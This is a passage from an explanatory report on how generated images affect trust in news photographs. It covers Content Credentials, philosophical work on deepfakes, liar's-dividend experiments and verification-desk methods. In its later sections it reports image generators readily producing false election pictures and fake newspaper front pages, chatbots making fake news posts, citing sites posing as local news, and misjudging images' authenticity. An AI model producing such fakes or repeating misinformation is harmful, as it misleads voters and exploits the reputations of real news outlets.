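A picture with credentials is almost certainly genuine, because a genuine picture is 50 times as likely as a fake to have them. But an editor who finds no credentials learns almost nothing, because the chance that the picture is fake rises only from 10 to 10.5 per cent.

Now suppose that 90 per cent of genuine photographs have credentials, and the share for fakes stays at 0.1 per cent.

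| | Genuine | Fake | Share that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| With camera credentials | 8,100 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Without them | 900 | 999 | 53% |

A missing record now raises the chance of a fake from 10 to 53 per cent. The general rule is

odds of a fake, given no credentials = odds before checking × (share of fakes without credentials ÷ share of genuine photographs without them)

If adoption is 5 per cent, the last fraction is 0.999 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, which hardly changes the odds. If adoption is 90 per cent, the fraction is 0.999 ÷ 0.10, or about 10.

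A missing record is stronger evidence of a fake when more genuine photographs still have their credentials by the time an editor or reader sees them. If 90 per cent of cameras signed their pictures but social media sites removed nine records in ten, only 9 per cent of genuine photographs would arrive with credentials. A missing record would then raise the chance of a fake only from 10 to about 11 per cent, so readers would gain very little from the cameras' signatures.

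Averages can also mislead. Suppose that 90 per cent of genuine photographs worldwide have credentials, but only 30 per cent of those from a poor mountain province do, because people there use older phones. For a picture from that province, missing credentials raise the chance of a fake from 10 to about 14 per cent. An editor who used the worldwide figure would estimate the chance at 53 per cent, and might reject most of the genuine pictures of an earthquake there.

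The value of *having* credentials depends on keeping them off fakes. If a fault like Nikon's let 2 per cent of fakes get them while adoption was at 5 per cent, the desk would receive 20 fakes with credentials alongside the 450 genuine photographs. The chance that a picture with credentials was fake would rise from 0.2 to about 4 per cent. That is still lower than the 10 per cent for pictures in general, but the desk could no longer safely skip other checks.

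### How far the records have spread

C2PA began formally testing products on 4 June 2025. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and the programme had a queue. Companies can also use the standard without passing the tests, but other programs may not read their records properly.

Phones could increase the number of signed photographs much faster than professional cameras. Google introduced Content Credentials on its Pixel 10 phone and announced in May 2026 that it would extend them to photographs and videos from the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. The iPhone's popularity gives Apple's system an advantage, but it works only on the newest Pro models and when the photographer has turned it on. Nikon's manual also describes a setting that the photographer switches on after importing a certificate from the company's online service. An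 ordinary witness to a flood is unlikely to have set up Apple's or Nikon's system beforehand.

Broadcasters have found it easier to add credentials in the camera than to carry them through the rest of production. BBC Research & Development's *Content Credentials* (2025) describes a trial of a video camera that signs footage as it records. The BBC helped to found C2PA, yet its researchers say that fitting credentials into news production is complex, and that this holds back organisations that are keen to try them. A picture may pass through an agency feed, an editing program, an archive and a web publishing system, and any of these can lose the record. Broadcasters in Japan also can't put the records on the broadcast signal, as Nobuyoshi Kodera (2026) reported for the news site ITmedia from a summit in Tokyo.

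Some official sources of handouts have also started using credentials. The US Department of Defense displays them on the website where it distributes its pictures and video. In October 2026 the British government announced a trial on some of its own content, in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. Credentials would let an editor confirm that a handout came from a ministry, but they wouldn't make the ministry a neutral source. A retouched family portrait from a palace could also have a valid signature.

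Social media platforms have a poor record of disclosing AI-generated content. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight major platforms. Several of the companies had promised to show users markers of such content, but only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, in a description that viewers had to open. The test was small, since it used only one video. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, has a copy of the Post's article.

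C2PA's guidance names LinkedIn and YouTube as platforms that display credentials, so the situation may have improved. But Make Influence, a marketing site, reports that most large platforms use the record to decide on a label, then remove the record from the file when they compress the picture. A journalist who downloads the picture then has no record to check, even if the platform still shows viewers a label.

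### Will readers look?

C2PA recommends showing a small icon first and letting interested readers open more detail in stages, to inform people without overwhelming them. But C2PA also warns in its deployment guidance that most people won't be familiar with the standard yet, and tells publishers to explain what the icon means.

The protest experiment gives little reason to expect many readers to open the panel. Only about one reader in nine seems to have taken in a plain line of text saying that the picture was AI-generated. With an icon, readers have to notice it, understand it and click it to learn the same thing, and those who click one on a photograph learn only that nothing is wrong.

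Use of Google's checking tools fits this pattern. IT Brief New Zealand reported in May 2026 that people had used verification in the Gemini app 50 million times. By then, Google had watermarked over 100 billion images and videos, or about 2,000 for every check. The comparison is rough because people have no reason to check most of those pictures, which their makers may never share. Still, people check pictures when they already have doubts.

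Credentials can be useful even if few readers open them. A picture desk could automatically check every incoming file and stop any whose record lists an AI generator. This might have helped Now Habersham, whose staff overlooked the notice on a stock picture. A fact-checker who opens a record can also inform thousands of people who haven't. In both cases, readers benefit because they trust the newspaper or fact-checker, and the credential helps justify that trust.

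### Safety, exclusion and false confidence

A record of who took a picture can endanger that person. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to give it to reporters anonymously. She uses editing software with C2PA because her distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. She has never used AI, but the record attached to her footage might reveal who she is.

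C2PA replies that its core standard doesn't require anyone's identity, and that names belong to optional extensions. In one of C2PA's own examples, a human rights organisation receives footage of police violence and redacts identifying information about the person who filmed it. This is a fair defence of the standard, but not of every product that uses it. The filmmaker had little choice about the software, and redaction by the recipient can't protect her if she has sent the file to the wrong person. Programs should therefore leave names out unless the user adds them to a particular file, and show the user what a file contains before it is sent.

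Apple claims that outsiders can't tell whether two Reference Images came from the same phone, and that it can revoke a fraudulent picture without exposing the photographer. Developers quoted by InfoQ objected that this anonymity depends on Apple's servers. That dependence might be more acceptable to a photographer hiding from local police than to one whose opponent could put legal pressure on Apple.

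WITNESS also wants cameras to have such features. Its staff began building tools for verifiable photographs and video about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as false. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Sam Gregory of WITNESS (2026) welcomes Apple's system for that reason, but he still has open questions. An activist may need both to prove that footage is real and to hide who filmed it.

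Small outlets and people with old equipment could also lose out if readers come to treat pictures without credentials as suspect. C2PA points out that its standard is free and that organisations of any size can adopt it. Free tools exist, but they take time to mature. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026) describes one for Drupal, a free system for running websites. In November 2026 the tool was an early test version, and its latest update had fixed several faults that could make it wrongly treat a file as trustworthy. A local newspaper with no technical staff would be unwise to rely on it yet.

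C2PA's advice on missing records is inconsistent. Its guide to the standard says that C2PA doesn't intend to create a two-tier system, and that nobody should judge a picture purely by whether it has credentials. Its deployment guidance, however, tells organisations to treat content with "missing or invalid" credentials cautiously. The two deserve different treatment, because genuine photographs in 2026 normally have no record, while an invalid one shows that the file or its record has changed since signing, or that something went wrong with the signature. An editor who sees an invalid record should find out which of these happened.

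Finally, people may believe a badge proves more than it does. A caption can be false even if the picture's credential is flawless, and a reader who has learned to look for the badge may check the caption less carefully. The research organisation RAND made a related criticism in its June 2026 analysis "Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security". According to Make Influence, RAND argued that C2PA can succeed only if everyone from the camera to the display consistently honours the standard.

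Content Credentials make some lies harder to tell. Without them, a faker needs only a convincing picture. Where genuine photographs usually have credentials, the faker must also deceive a trusted signer or explain why the picture has none. Publishers could reduce the remaining risk by stating what the software has checked, as in "Photograph, signed by a Nikon camera at 14.10 on Tuesday, cropped by the agency", instead of just labelling the picture "trusted".

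## Whether doubt spreads to genuine photographs

Most genuine photographs still reach readers without a signed record, so readers have to fall back on what they believe about news pictures in general. Critics of undisclosed synthetic illustrations fear that the practice wears this belief away. Their reasoning, the erosion argument, has four steps:

1. Outlets publish generated pictures without saying so.
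2. Readers learn this or suspect it.
3. Readers can't tell which pictures are generated.
4. So readers discount all news pictures, including genuine photographs.

Five British newsrooms published such pictures after the Afghan earthquake. But searches suggest that large outlets seldom pass them off as photographs of events, and nobody has measured how often small outlets do.

There is less evidence that readers have noticed AI-generated pictures in the news. People in the Dutch focus groups run by Strikovic and Cools encountered them mostly on Instagram and TikTok, according to *Audiences doubt the benefits of AI-generated imagery in news*. But people readily express suspicion when a researcher asks about a particular picture, and 43 per cent of readers in the protest experiment thought even the credited photograph was AI-generated.

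The best-supported claim is that readers can't tell which pictures are generated. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports an online quiz in which 165 players each sorted 20 images into real and generated. They averaged 54 per cent correct, compared with the 50 per cent or so expected from guessing.

People did better in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), which tested one group on everyday scenes and another on what the researchers called special scenarios. Both groups recognised about 80 per cent of the real photographs, but the everyday group caught 58 per cent of the generated pictures and the special-scenario group caught 40 per cent. When asked which answer they lean towards if they can't decide, 70 per cent of the everyday group and 89 per cent of the special-scenario group chose "AI-generated", which the researchers describe as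 a crisis of trust.

The participants' answers suggest a milder effect. The accuracy figures imply that half the pictures were generated, so the everyday group must have answered "AI" about 39 per cent of the time and the special-scenario group about 30 per cent. The group that said it was more suspicious accepted more fakes. Perhaps people seldom felt unsure and were confidently wrong. In any case, people who say they distrust pictures may still believe a particular picture they are shown.

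### What a picture is worth when fakes are common

The philosopher Don Fallis argues that fakes reduce the information that even genuine pictures carry. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains the argument with Fallis's example of coral snakes, whose bright bands signal to predators that they are venomous. Some harmless king snakes have similar bands, and where they live alongside coral snakes, the bands are a less reliable sign of venom, even though the coral snakes are just as venomous.

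For a photograph, what matters is how much likelier it is to turn up if the event happened than if it didn't. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain bridge has collapsed, and then sees a picture of it lying in the river. The odds of a collapse were 1 to 9 before the picture. Afterwards they are

odds after = odds before × (chance of such a picture if the bridge collapsed ÷ chance of such a picture if it didn't)

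If the picture is 50 times more likely to appear after a real collapse than without one, the odds become 50 to 9, or about 85 per cent. If convincing fakes are so common that the picture is only 5 times more likely, the odds become 5 to 9, or about 36 per cent. Even if the reader sees the same genuine photograph in both cases, the reasonable conclusion in the second is that the bridge is probably still standing.

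These figures don't account for the picture's source. A newspaper's reader should instead ask how likely that newspaper is to print such a picture, which depends on how well it checks. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Where the picture appears | Chance of seeing it if the bridge collapsed | Chance of seeing it if it didn't | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, when fakes are rare | 50% | 1% | 50 | 85% |
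| Online, when fakes are common | 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% |
| In a newspaper that stops nine fakes in ten | 50% | 1% | 50 | 85% |
| In a newspaper that also turns away half the genuine photographs | 25% | 1% | 25 | 74% |
| In a newspaper that stops nine fakes in ten but makes its own | 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% |

A newspaper with a reliable record can therefore keep the higher figure however many fakes circulate elsewhere. It can even be overcautious, since rejecting half the genuine photographs lowers belief much less than letting the fakes through. The last row describes a newspaper that checks outside pictures well but illustrates some stories about cracked or ageing bridges with unlabelled, realistic pictures of collapsed ones. If it does this in 9 per cent of the cases where no bridge fell, it loses all the belief its checking had gained. A label would prevent most of the loss, because readers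 who saw it would leave those pictures out of the calculation.

The reader also has to know how careful the newspaper is. Someone who lumps all sources together will put the chance that a careful newspaper's photograph is genuine at 36 per cent when it should be 85. This mistake is the harm described in the erosion argument. Some of the doubt people now feel about pictures is correct, however, because a random picture online is weaker evidence than it was ten years ago.

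A second picture can restore some of the lost information. If two photographers who have never met each supply a picture with a ratio of 5, the ratios multiply to 25 and belief rises to 74 per cent. The ratios can be multiplied only if the pictures are independent. If one person made both with an image generator, the second would add almost nothing.

Fallis described the danger more starkly in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), saying that easily made fakes would leave photographs and videos "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". But a drawing from a trusted witness can be good evidence, and in a later interview, Northeastern Global News' *How one philosopher is thinking about the problem of deepfakes*, Fallis advised people to ask who the source of a video is and whether its content is plausible. Those questions correspond to the ratio and the prior odds in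 the formula.

Harris adds that a fake weakens genuine pictures only if it is convincing and relevant to them. He points out that most deepfakes are pornographic, yet they hardly affect what anyone can learn from a video of a politician's speech. By the same reasoning, a generated image of a stethoscope above a health story should have little effect on what readers can learn from a photograph of a protest. Harris admits that he can't say exactly which fakes are relevant, and readers may count more of them than a philosopher would. He also thinks that fakes are more likely to weaken a picture of a politician using a slur than one of a politician uttering a platitude, because few people would bother to fake the platitude.

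How much a few fakes matter depends on the standard a belief has to meet. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* examines a strict standard, on which a true belief isn't knowledge if it could easily have been false. By that standard, even one sophisticated fake among many genuine videos can prevent a viewer from gaining knowledge from a genuine one, because the viewer could easily have watched the fake instead. The paper presents this sweeping result as a problem. On Fallis's account, one fake in thousands barely changes the ratio. Readers deciding whether to believe a news photograph need a high probability of being right more than knowledge in the strict sense, so Fallis's account fits the question of visual trust better. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accepts that deepfakes may produce more false positives, but uses a richer theory of animal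 signals to argue that the threat could still be negligible.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that audio and video recordings keep testimony, the things people tell each other, honest. Sometimes recordings correct false testimony afterwards. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his own office proved otherwise. More often, in her view, recordings deter false testimony, since anyone who describes a public event knows that a camera may have been running.

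She fears a series of "backstop crises", public disputes in which somebody plausibly dismisses a recording as a deepfake. These disputes can do damage even if the fakes convince no one. After enough of them, people might treat every recording like personal testimony and trust it only as far as its maker's reputation warrants. Witnesses would then have less reason to tell the truth, because they could dismiss any awkward recording as a deepfake.

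Rini considers the objection that Photoshop had been widely available for decades without causing such a collapse. She replies that video and audio grip people more than stills do, because they unfold over time as ordinary experience does. That reply gives no reason to fear for news photographs, but another of her replies does apply to them. People who doubted a recording could ask for a second one that matched, which was hard to fake until machine learning made it easy. An image generator can likewise produce a second picture of a collapsed bridge, seen from the opposite bank.

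In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) disputes the predictions of both Fallis and Rini, partly because he doubts that deepfake technology is well suited to making believable political misinformation. That doubt was easier to defend in 2022, before generated pictures became so hard to recognise.

Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that people have always relied on more than the camera when they trust a recording. He compares recordings with instruments such as thermometers, which people can trust only because others design, operate and maintain them properly. Readers of news photographs likewise depend on a practice in which photographers learn not to fake pictures and colleagues punish those who do. Fakes that break these rules make the practice less reliable, but it was never perfect, so he sees the change as one of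 degree.

Habgood-Coote's evidence is historical. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, whose photographs showed "spirits" beside the sitters, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1884 a writer in a photographic journal said that all photographs were altered to some degree before newspapers printed them. The New York Evening Graphic later illustrated current events with staged composites that it called composographs. Habgood-Coote draws on the historian Andie Tucher to describe how journalists gradually built a professional identity around reporting facts. "Fake," once a neutral word for a technique, became an insult. Manipulated news photographs were less common after the 1930s.

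This history shows that a profession can establish honest practice after years of routine faking. It is weaker evidence about readers, because nobody polled them about photographs in 1884. That change also took several decades, and newspapers now compete for attention with millions of people outside the profession, who have no professional standing to lose.

If Habgood-Coote is right, newsroom conduct matters more than critics of the erosion argument sometimes allow. The practice that readers rely on includes editors but never included strangers who post fakes. An editor who knowingly publishes a realistic generated picture without a label therefore weakens the rule that made the outlet's photographs believable. Habgood-Coote's reply is reassuring about strangers' deepfakes, but offers little reassurance about newspapers' undisclosed use of generated pictures.

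### When politicians call true reports fake

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The tactic doesn't require AI. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photographs dating from 2012. But AI makes the excuse easier to offer. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) mentions a politician who publicly called an authentic photograph of his opponent AI-generated. In The American Prospect (2026), Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, a university project on trustworthy data, cites people who dismissed genuine videos of a confrontation between immigration officers and Alex Pretti.

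*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) warns that anyone can use a public detector's mistake to discredit a real photograph. One example is a war picture with two versions, one showing a burnt corpse and the other a dog. Adversa, a forensic company, established that the corpse was real and the dog was the alteration.

These cases show that people try the tactic, but not that it works. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video instead. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a response attributed to the politician.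 In four of the experiments, the politician either said nothing or called the story false. Some of these denials stressed how hard it is to know what is real, and others blamed political opponents.

After a written report, claims that stressed uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and claims that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed.

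Video was much harder to dismiss. The researchers made four comparisons using video and found a gain in only one, when politicians blamed their opponents in November 2022, just after an election. That gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, might have reflected the heated moment or growing awareness of deepfakes. In the first experiment, 22 per cent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 8 per cent when it was repeated 21 months later.

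Participants in the last experiment answered a direct question about whether the politician "really said" the offensive words quoted in a written report. Among those who saw no denial, 44 per cent believed the politician had said them, compared with 36 per cent after the appeal to uncertainty and 35 per cent after the attack on opponents. Earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no clear change in belief, so politicians may also gain support in other ways, perhaps by looking combative.

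The liar's dividend may not depend on fear of fakes. One experiment compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a flat denial that didn't mention misinformation. The appeal won more support than the apology, by 0.10 standard deviations, but its advantage over the flat denial was small enough to be due to chance.

The result most relevant to the erosion argument is that participants who saw a politician cry "fake" trusted the media no less than those who saw the politician stay silent. However, trust was already low, between 23 and 33 per cent, and one false claim in a survey is far weaker than years of them. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a cry of "fake" than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the reporters were right. In a further experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check could eliminate the politician's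 gain.

None of these experiments tested a still photograph. Denying a photograph would probably work less well than denying a written report, but better than denying a video did in 2021, since people have known for longer that photographs can be faked. Video's advantage may have shrunk since then as fakes improved.

### Warnings, labels and general suspicion

The clearest evidence that doubt spreads to genuine material comes from experiments on warnings about fakes. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two survey experiments in which some participants learned about deepfakes before they watched political videos. The information made these participants more likely to think the videos they watched were fake, including real ones, and did not help them spot manipulated videos.

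Researchers distinguish truth discrimination, the ability to tell true from false, from deception bias, a general tendency to call things false. A warning can increase deception bias without improving truth discrimination. *Echoes of Doubt*, which applies this distinction to lessons about generative AI, cites earlier findings that some of the most widely used remedies for misinformation reduce false beliefs but also increase scepticism.

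Practice with examples seems to work better than a warning alone. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, people recognised 42 per cent of generated pictures without examples and 56 per cent with a few examples. Their accuracy on real photographs also rose, from 78 to 82 per cent. Learning to spot fakes therefore need not make readers doubt real photographs. The examples showed people what to look for, but these clues may disappear as generators improve.

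A label on one picture can also change how people judge others. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims shown with generated images. The labels also made people more sceptical of true claims shown with labelled images and more willing to believe false claims shown with human-made ones. The last result runs against the erosion argument because pictures without labels gained credibility. Readers apparently took "not AI" to mean "true", which would help anyone who attaches a false caption to a real photograph.

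In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan designed a pre-registered experiment to test whether people who see labelled images judge unlabelled ones differently. Their setting was social media, where a missing label is little evidence that an image is genuine. In an audit that LeeYouk cites, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube together labelled only 61 per cent of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin.

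Research on text suggests that mixing real and generated material causes suspicion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people penalise AI-written content when they believe that some of the material around it is AI-generated and some is not. A news site that mixes unlabelled generated pictures with photographs creates similar conditions. But the effect may differ for pictures, because people don't expect an online listing or a book review to record an event as a news photograph does.

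Seeing an image repeatedly, however, reduces doubt about it. American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media* describes an experiment in which participants saw a series of real and generated images, then saw them again among new ones. They found the familiar images more credible, whether or not AI had made them. Someone who sees many generated pictures every day may become more suspicious of pictures in general but more inclined to believe the ones they see repeatedly.

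A genuine photograph can attract doubt even when its publisher has done nothing wrong. Social Science Space's *The Next Frontier* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of the Earth beyond the Moon's horizon, which astronauts on NASA's Artemis II mission took in April 2026. Anyone can now generate a similar image in seconds. The photograph remains strong evidence because NASA took responsibility for it and the whole world could follow the mission, but viewers can't see either of those reasons in the picture itself.

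### How much of the doubt comes from newsrooms?

Newspapers are probably a minor source of the generated pictures that people see. The Dutch participants saw them on social media, and the people LeeYouk interviewed seem to have done so too. One interviewee had struggled to correct a parent who shared fabricated footage, and now increasingly assumed that online content was synthetic. This is one person's account, but it shows how someone could come to doubt pictures even if newspapers had done nothing wrong.

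Newsrooms also contribute to this doubt by writing about fakes. Ternovski and colleagues note the extensive press coverage of the dangers of deepfakes, much of it urging voters to be critical of political videos. If their findings carry over to news pictures, an honest article about fakes could make readers doubt more genuine photographs than an unnoticed, undisclosed illustration would. Readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung who learned how hard generated images are to spot trusted the news slightly less. Exposed incidents probably combine both effects, since readers learn that fakes are hard to recognise and that a newspaper printed one.

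Newsrooms could still add a lot of doubt about genuine photographs relative to the number of fakes they publish. Readers expect little of a stranger on TikTok, so another fake there barely changes their opinion. They expect more of a newspaper, so a fake gives them more reason to revise their view of the photographs it publishes. This follows from both Fallis's ratios and Habgood-Coote's account of professional rules, but neither measured it.

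No study appears to have tested whether newsrooms' undisclosed use of generated pictures makes people doubt genuine photographs. Readers in the protest experiment saw a generated picture and were asked about the outlet and that picture, but not about any photograph they saw afterwards. Li and Lu's evidence is about trust in the outlet. According to LeeYouk, they found that generated news images lowered that trust compared with photographs, and that readers reacted better to an explanation about protecting someone's privacy than to one about saving money.

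A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could tell one group of readers that a named newspaper had printed generated pictures without labels, tell another the same about anonymous social media accounts, give a third only a general warning, and tell a fourth nothing. Everyone would then judge genuine photographs from the named newspaper, its competitors and unknown accounts. If the erosion argument is right, readers who heard about the newspaper would also doubt its competitors' photographs. If they doubted only the newspaper's photographs, its competitors could keep their readers' trust by not printing unlabelled generated pictures themselves.

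## How well the news system withstands deliberate visual fakes

A newspaper that never generates pictures can still lose readers' trust by printing someone else's fake. The lasting damage from deliberate fakes depends on how many of them newsrooms stop before publication, how quickly newsrooms correct the rest, and whether readers can find the outlets that do both. Undisclosed illustrations can weaken each of these defenses, even if they mislead nobody about an event.

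### How easily people can make fakes

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests image generators by asking for pictures that support claims it knows to be false. In late October 2026, its *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* reported that OpenAI's new generator made false images of candidates in the US midterm elections in 80 per cent of cases. On 4 December, its *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* reported that the generator also readily produced fake front pages of real newspapers, carrying false stories about European leaders.

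Google's Nano Banana Pro did no better in an earlier test. NewsGuard prompted it with 30 false claims from October and November 2025, and it produced a picture for every one at the first attempt, usually within seconds. This result suggests that it would produce pictures for more than 90 per cent of similar requests.

OpenAI's tools seem to refuse requests for fake pictures much less often than they used to. In August 2024 NewsGuard asked image generators to illustrate 20 false claims, and got 16 pictures from Grok, nine from Midjourney and two from OpenAI's DALL·E. In a later test published by the Columbia Journalism Review, researchers asked six generators to place fifteen public figures at a protest, and ChatGPT did so for about half of them. The tests used different requests, so they don't measure the change precisely.

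The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, got a more favourable result for OpenAI than NewsGuard did, in tests about election fraud rather than candidates. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran the centre's spring tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. That company was apparently OpenAI, because *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ChatGPT now answered requests about election fraud with cartoons. A safeguard that covers invented ballot fraud does not necessarily cover an invented scene with a politician.

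Companies can stop their chatbots from making fake news posts if they choose to. The German newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots for posts that imitated real news outlets and contained a made-up claim. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*, ChatGPT made almost all of the requested posts and its fakes were the most convincing, Copilot added a visible AI label, and Meta AI refused the false claim. German outlets were easier to fake than English-language ones.

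People already imitate trusted news brands. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Charlie Hebdo Cover On French Protests* (2026) examined an invented cover of the French satirical magazine that spread in October. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian impersonation of trusted news brands rose by 850 per cent in a year. A fake front page exploits a newspaper's reputation without going through its editors, so even an excellent picture desk can't stop it before publication.

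In the 2024 US election, many of the viral pictures and videos that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, examined were "cheap fakes", genuine material that someone had deceptively edited without AI.

### How a verification desk checks a picture

A verification desk, the team that checks material from outside the newsroom, tries to find out who took a picture, where and when. The desk searches for the earliest copy online, contacts the person who posted it, and asks for the original file and any frames taken just before and after. Someone who copied a picture usually has only one frame, although an AI image generator can now produce more.

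Automated tools help with some fakes. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu In Front Of Whiteboard Plan* (2026) describes a supposed photograph of Israel's prime minister that an online tool traced to OpenAI's software. Lead Stories also looked for matching reports from established news outlets and found none. Missing coverage is evidence of a fake when the picture shows a prime minister, whom many photographers follow, but it would be weak evidence for a picture of a village in Kunar.

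To establish the place, the desk compares hills, buildings and road signs with satellite and street-level pictures. For the time, it can check weather records or measure shadows:

tan(sun's angle above the horizon) = height of an object ÷ length of its shadow

If a picture of a flooded street in Lyon shows a three-metre post casting a 5.2-metre shadow, the sun was about 30 degrees above the horizon. On 21 December the sun in Lyon reaches only about 21 degrees, so a caption giving that date must be wrong. Perspective makes shadows hard to measure, but even a rough angle can rule out many dates.

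These checks work well against an old photograph with a new caption or an invented street that matches no real one, but badly against "hybrid AI" images, the verification expert Henk van Ess's term for real photographs with one altered detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. The hills and shadows are genuine, but the badge changes which army readers think was there. Van Ess recommends combining detectors with traditional detective work because either alone will probably fail.

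*When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises the Columbia Journalism Review interviews in which Van Ess made these remarks. Other investigators said they had too little material to compare pictures with. Alison Killing of the Financial Times said that far less footage came out of Iran and Gaza than out of Syria and Ukraine. The satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily pictures of the Middle East in April 2026. Google then briefly added a feature to Google Earth that could generate fake satellite views, and withdrew it after criticism.

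Scarce footage can lead to mistakes even when none of it is fake. After the explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza in October 2023, news organisations studied the same bystander video and reached conflicting conclusions. The Associated Press amended its investigation when new videos appeared but kept its broader assessment.

Thorough checks are also expensive. In July 2026 PolitiFact investigated whether a photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell was AI-generated. Matthew Stamm of Drexel University and a doctoral student analysed the pixels, while Hany Farid's team studied the faces, lighting and shading. Neither team found evidence of AI. A local newspaper can't call on two forensic teams for every doubtful picture, and even their findings wouldn't show when a photograph was taken. Manisha Ganguly of The Guardian told the Columbia Journalism Review that investigators once needed little more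 than a laptop and a phone but may now need costly software.

Undisclosed illustrations could make deliberate fakes harder to detect. If a reputable news site runs a realistic, unlabelled illustration of a flood, another newsroom checking a fake photograph of that flood may treat the illustration as confirmation. The site's own staff may also find the illustration in their archive later and reuse it as a photograph. A visible label would prevent the first mistake, but preventing the second also requires a note in the archive.

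### When a fake gets through

A newspaper can easily disprove a fake of its front page by showing the real one, but getting the correction to people who saw the fake is harder. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard counted 382 appearances of 27 false midterm claims on 12 platforms, more than half of them on X. The news agency AFP reported that 93.1 per cent of false midterm claims had no Community Note, the correction that X's users can attach to a post. These figures cover false claims of every kind, not only visual fakes, and a note is only one way to correct a post.

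Chatbots don't reliably pass on corrections either. Full Fact (2026) asked several of them about fake content and false claims, and multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its own articles. Ahmed reports that when the Brennan Center's researchers showed chatbots generated pictures and asked whether they were authentic, most answered wrongly, even about pictures they had made themselves. The chatbots still failed after California began requiring AI companies to offer detection tools, so asking a chatbot is a poor substitute for using those tools.

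An outlet's record affects how readily readers believe its denials. Suppose someone circulates a fake newspaper front page with a generated photograph of a riot. The newspaper's denial is easy to believe if it has never printed a generated picture. If readers know that it has published such pictures without labels, the fake is more plausible, and they have more reason to suspect that the paper is hiding a mistake.

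### Finding a reliable source

Readers also have to tell newspapers from imitations. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 French-language news sites with AI-generated content, and fewer than 300 operators run most of them. Jordaan (2026) explains in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that Manach began in 2024, when Google Alerts sent him to unfamiliar sites whose journalists turned out not to exist. Their articles were translations or AI paraphrases of other people's reporting. The sites try to rank highly in Google's recommendations and earn money from advertising. The count doesn't measure how many people read each site.

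Readers can't always rely on a publication's familiar name. According to *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists*, from GIJN, a network of investigative reporters, the site Futurism found that one company had bought dozens of legitimate publications and filled them with thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas. Longtime readers had no obvious reason to stop trusting these publications, but the company later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people".

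Chatbots can also cite sites that pose as local newspapers. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives. In 19 responses, about half the total, ChatGPT cited a network of such sites that promoted Democratic candidates. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate.

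Generated pictures can be a clue that a local news site is fake. Pixel Envy's search of stock pictures found many more generated war images on fake local news sites than on legitimate ones. When a reliable newspaper uses unlabelled generated pictures, it makes this clue less useful, though only for readers who can recognise such pictures.

### How often readers recognise generated pictures

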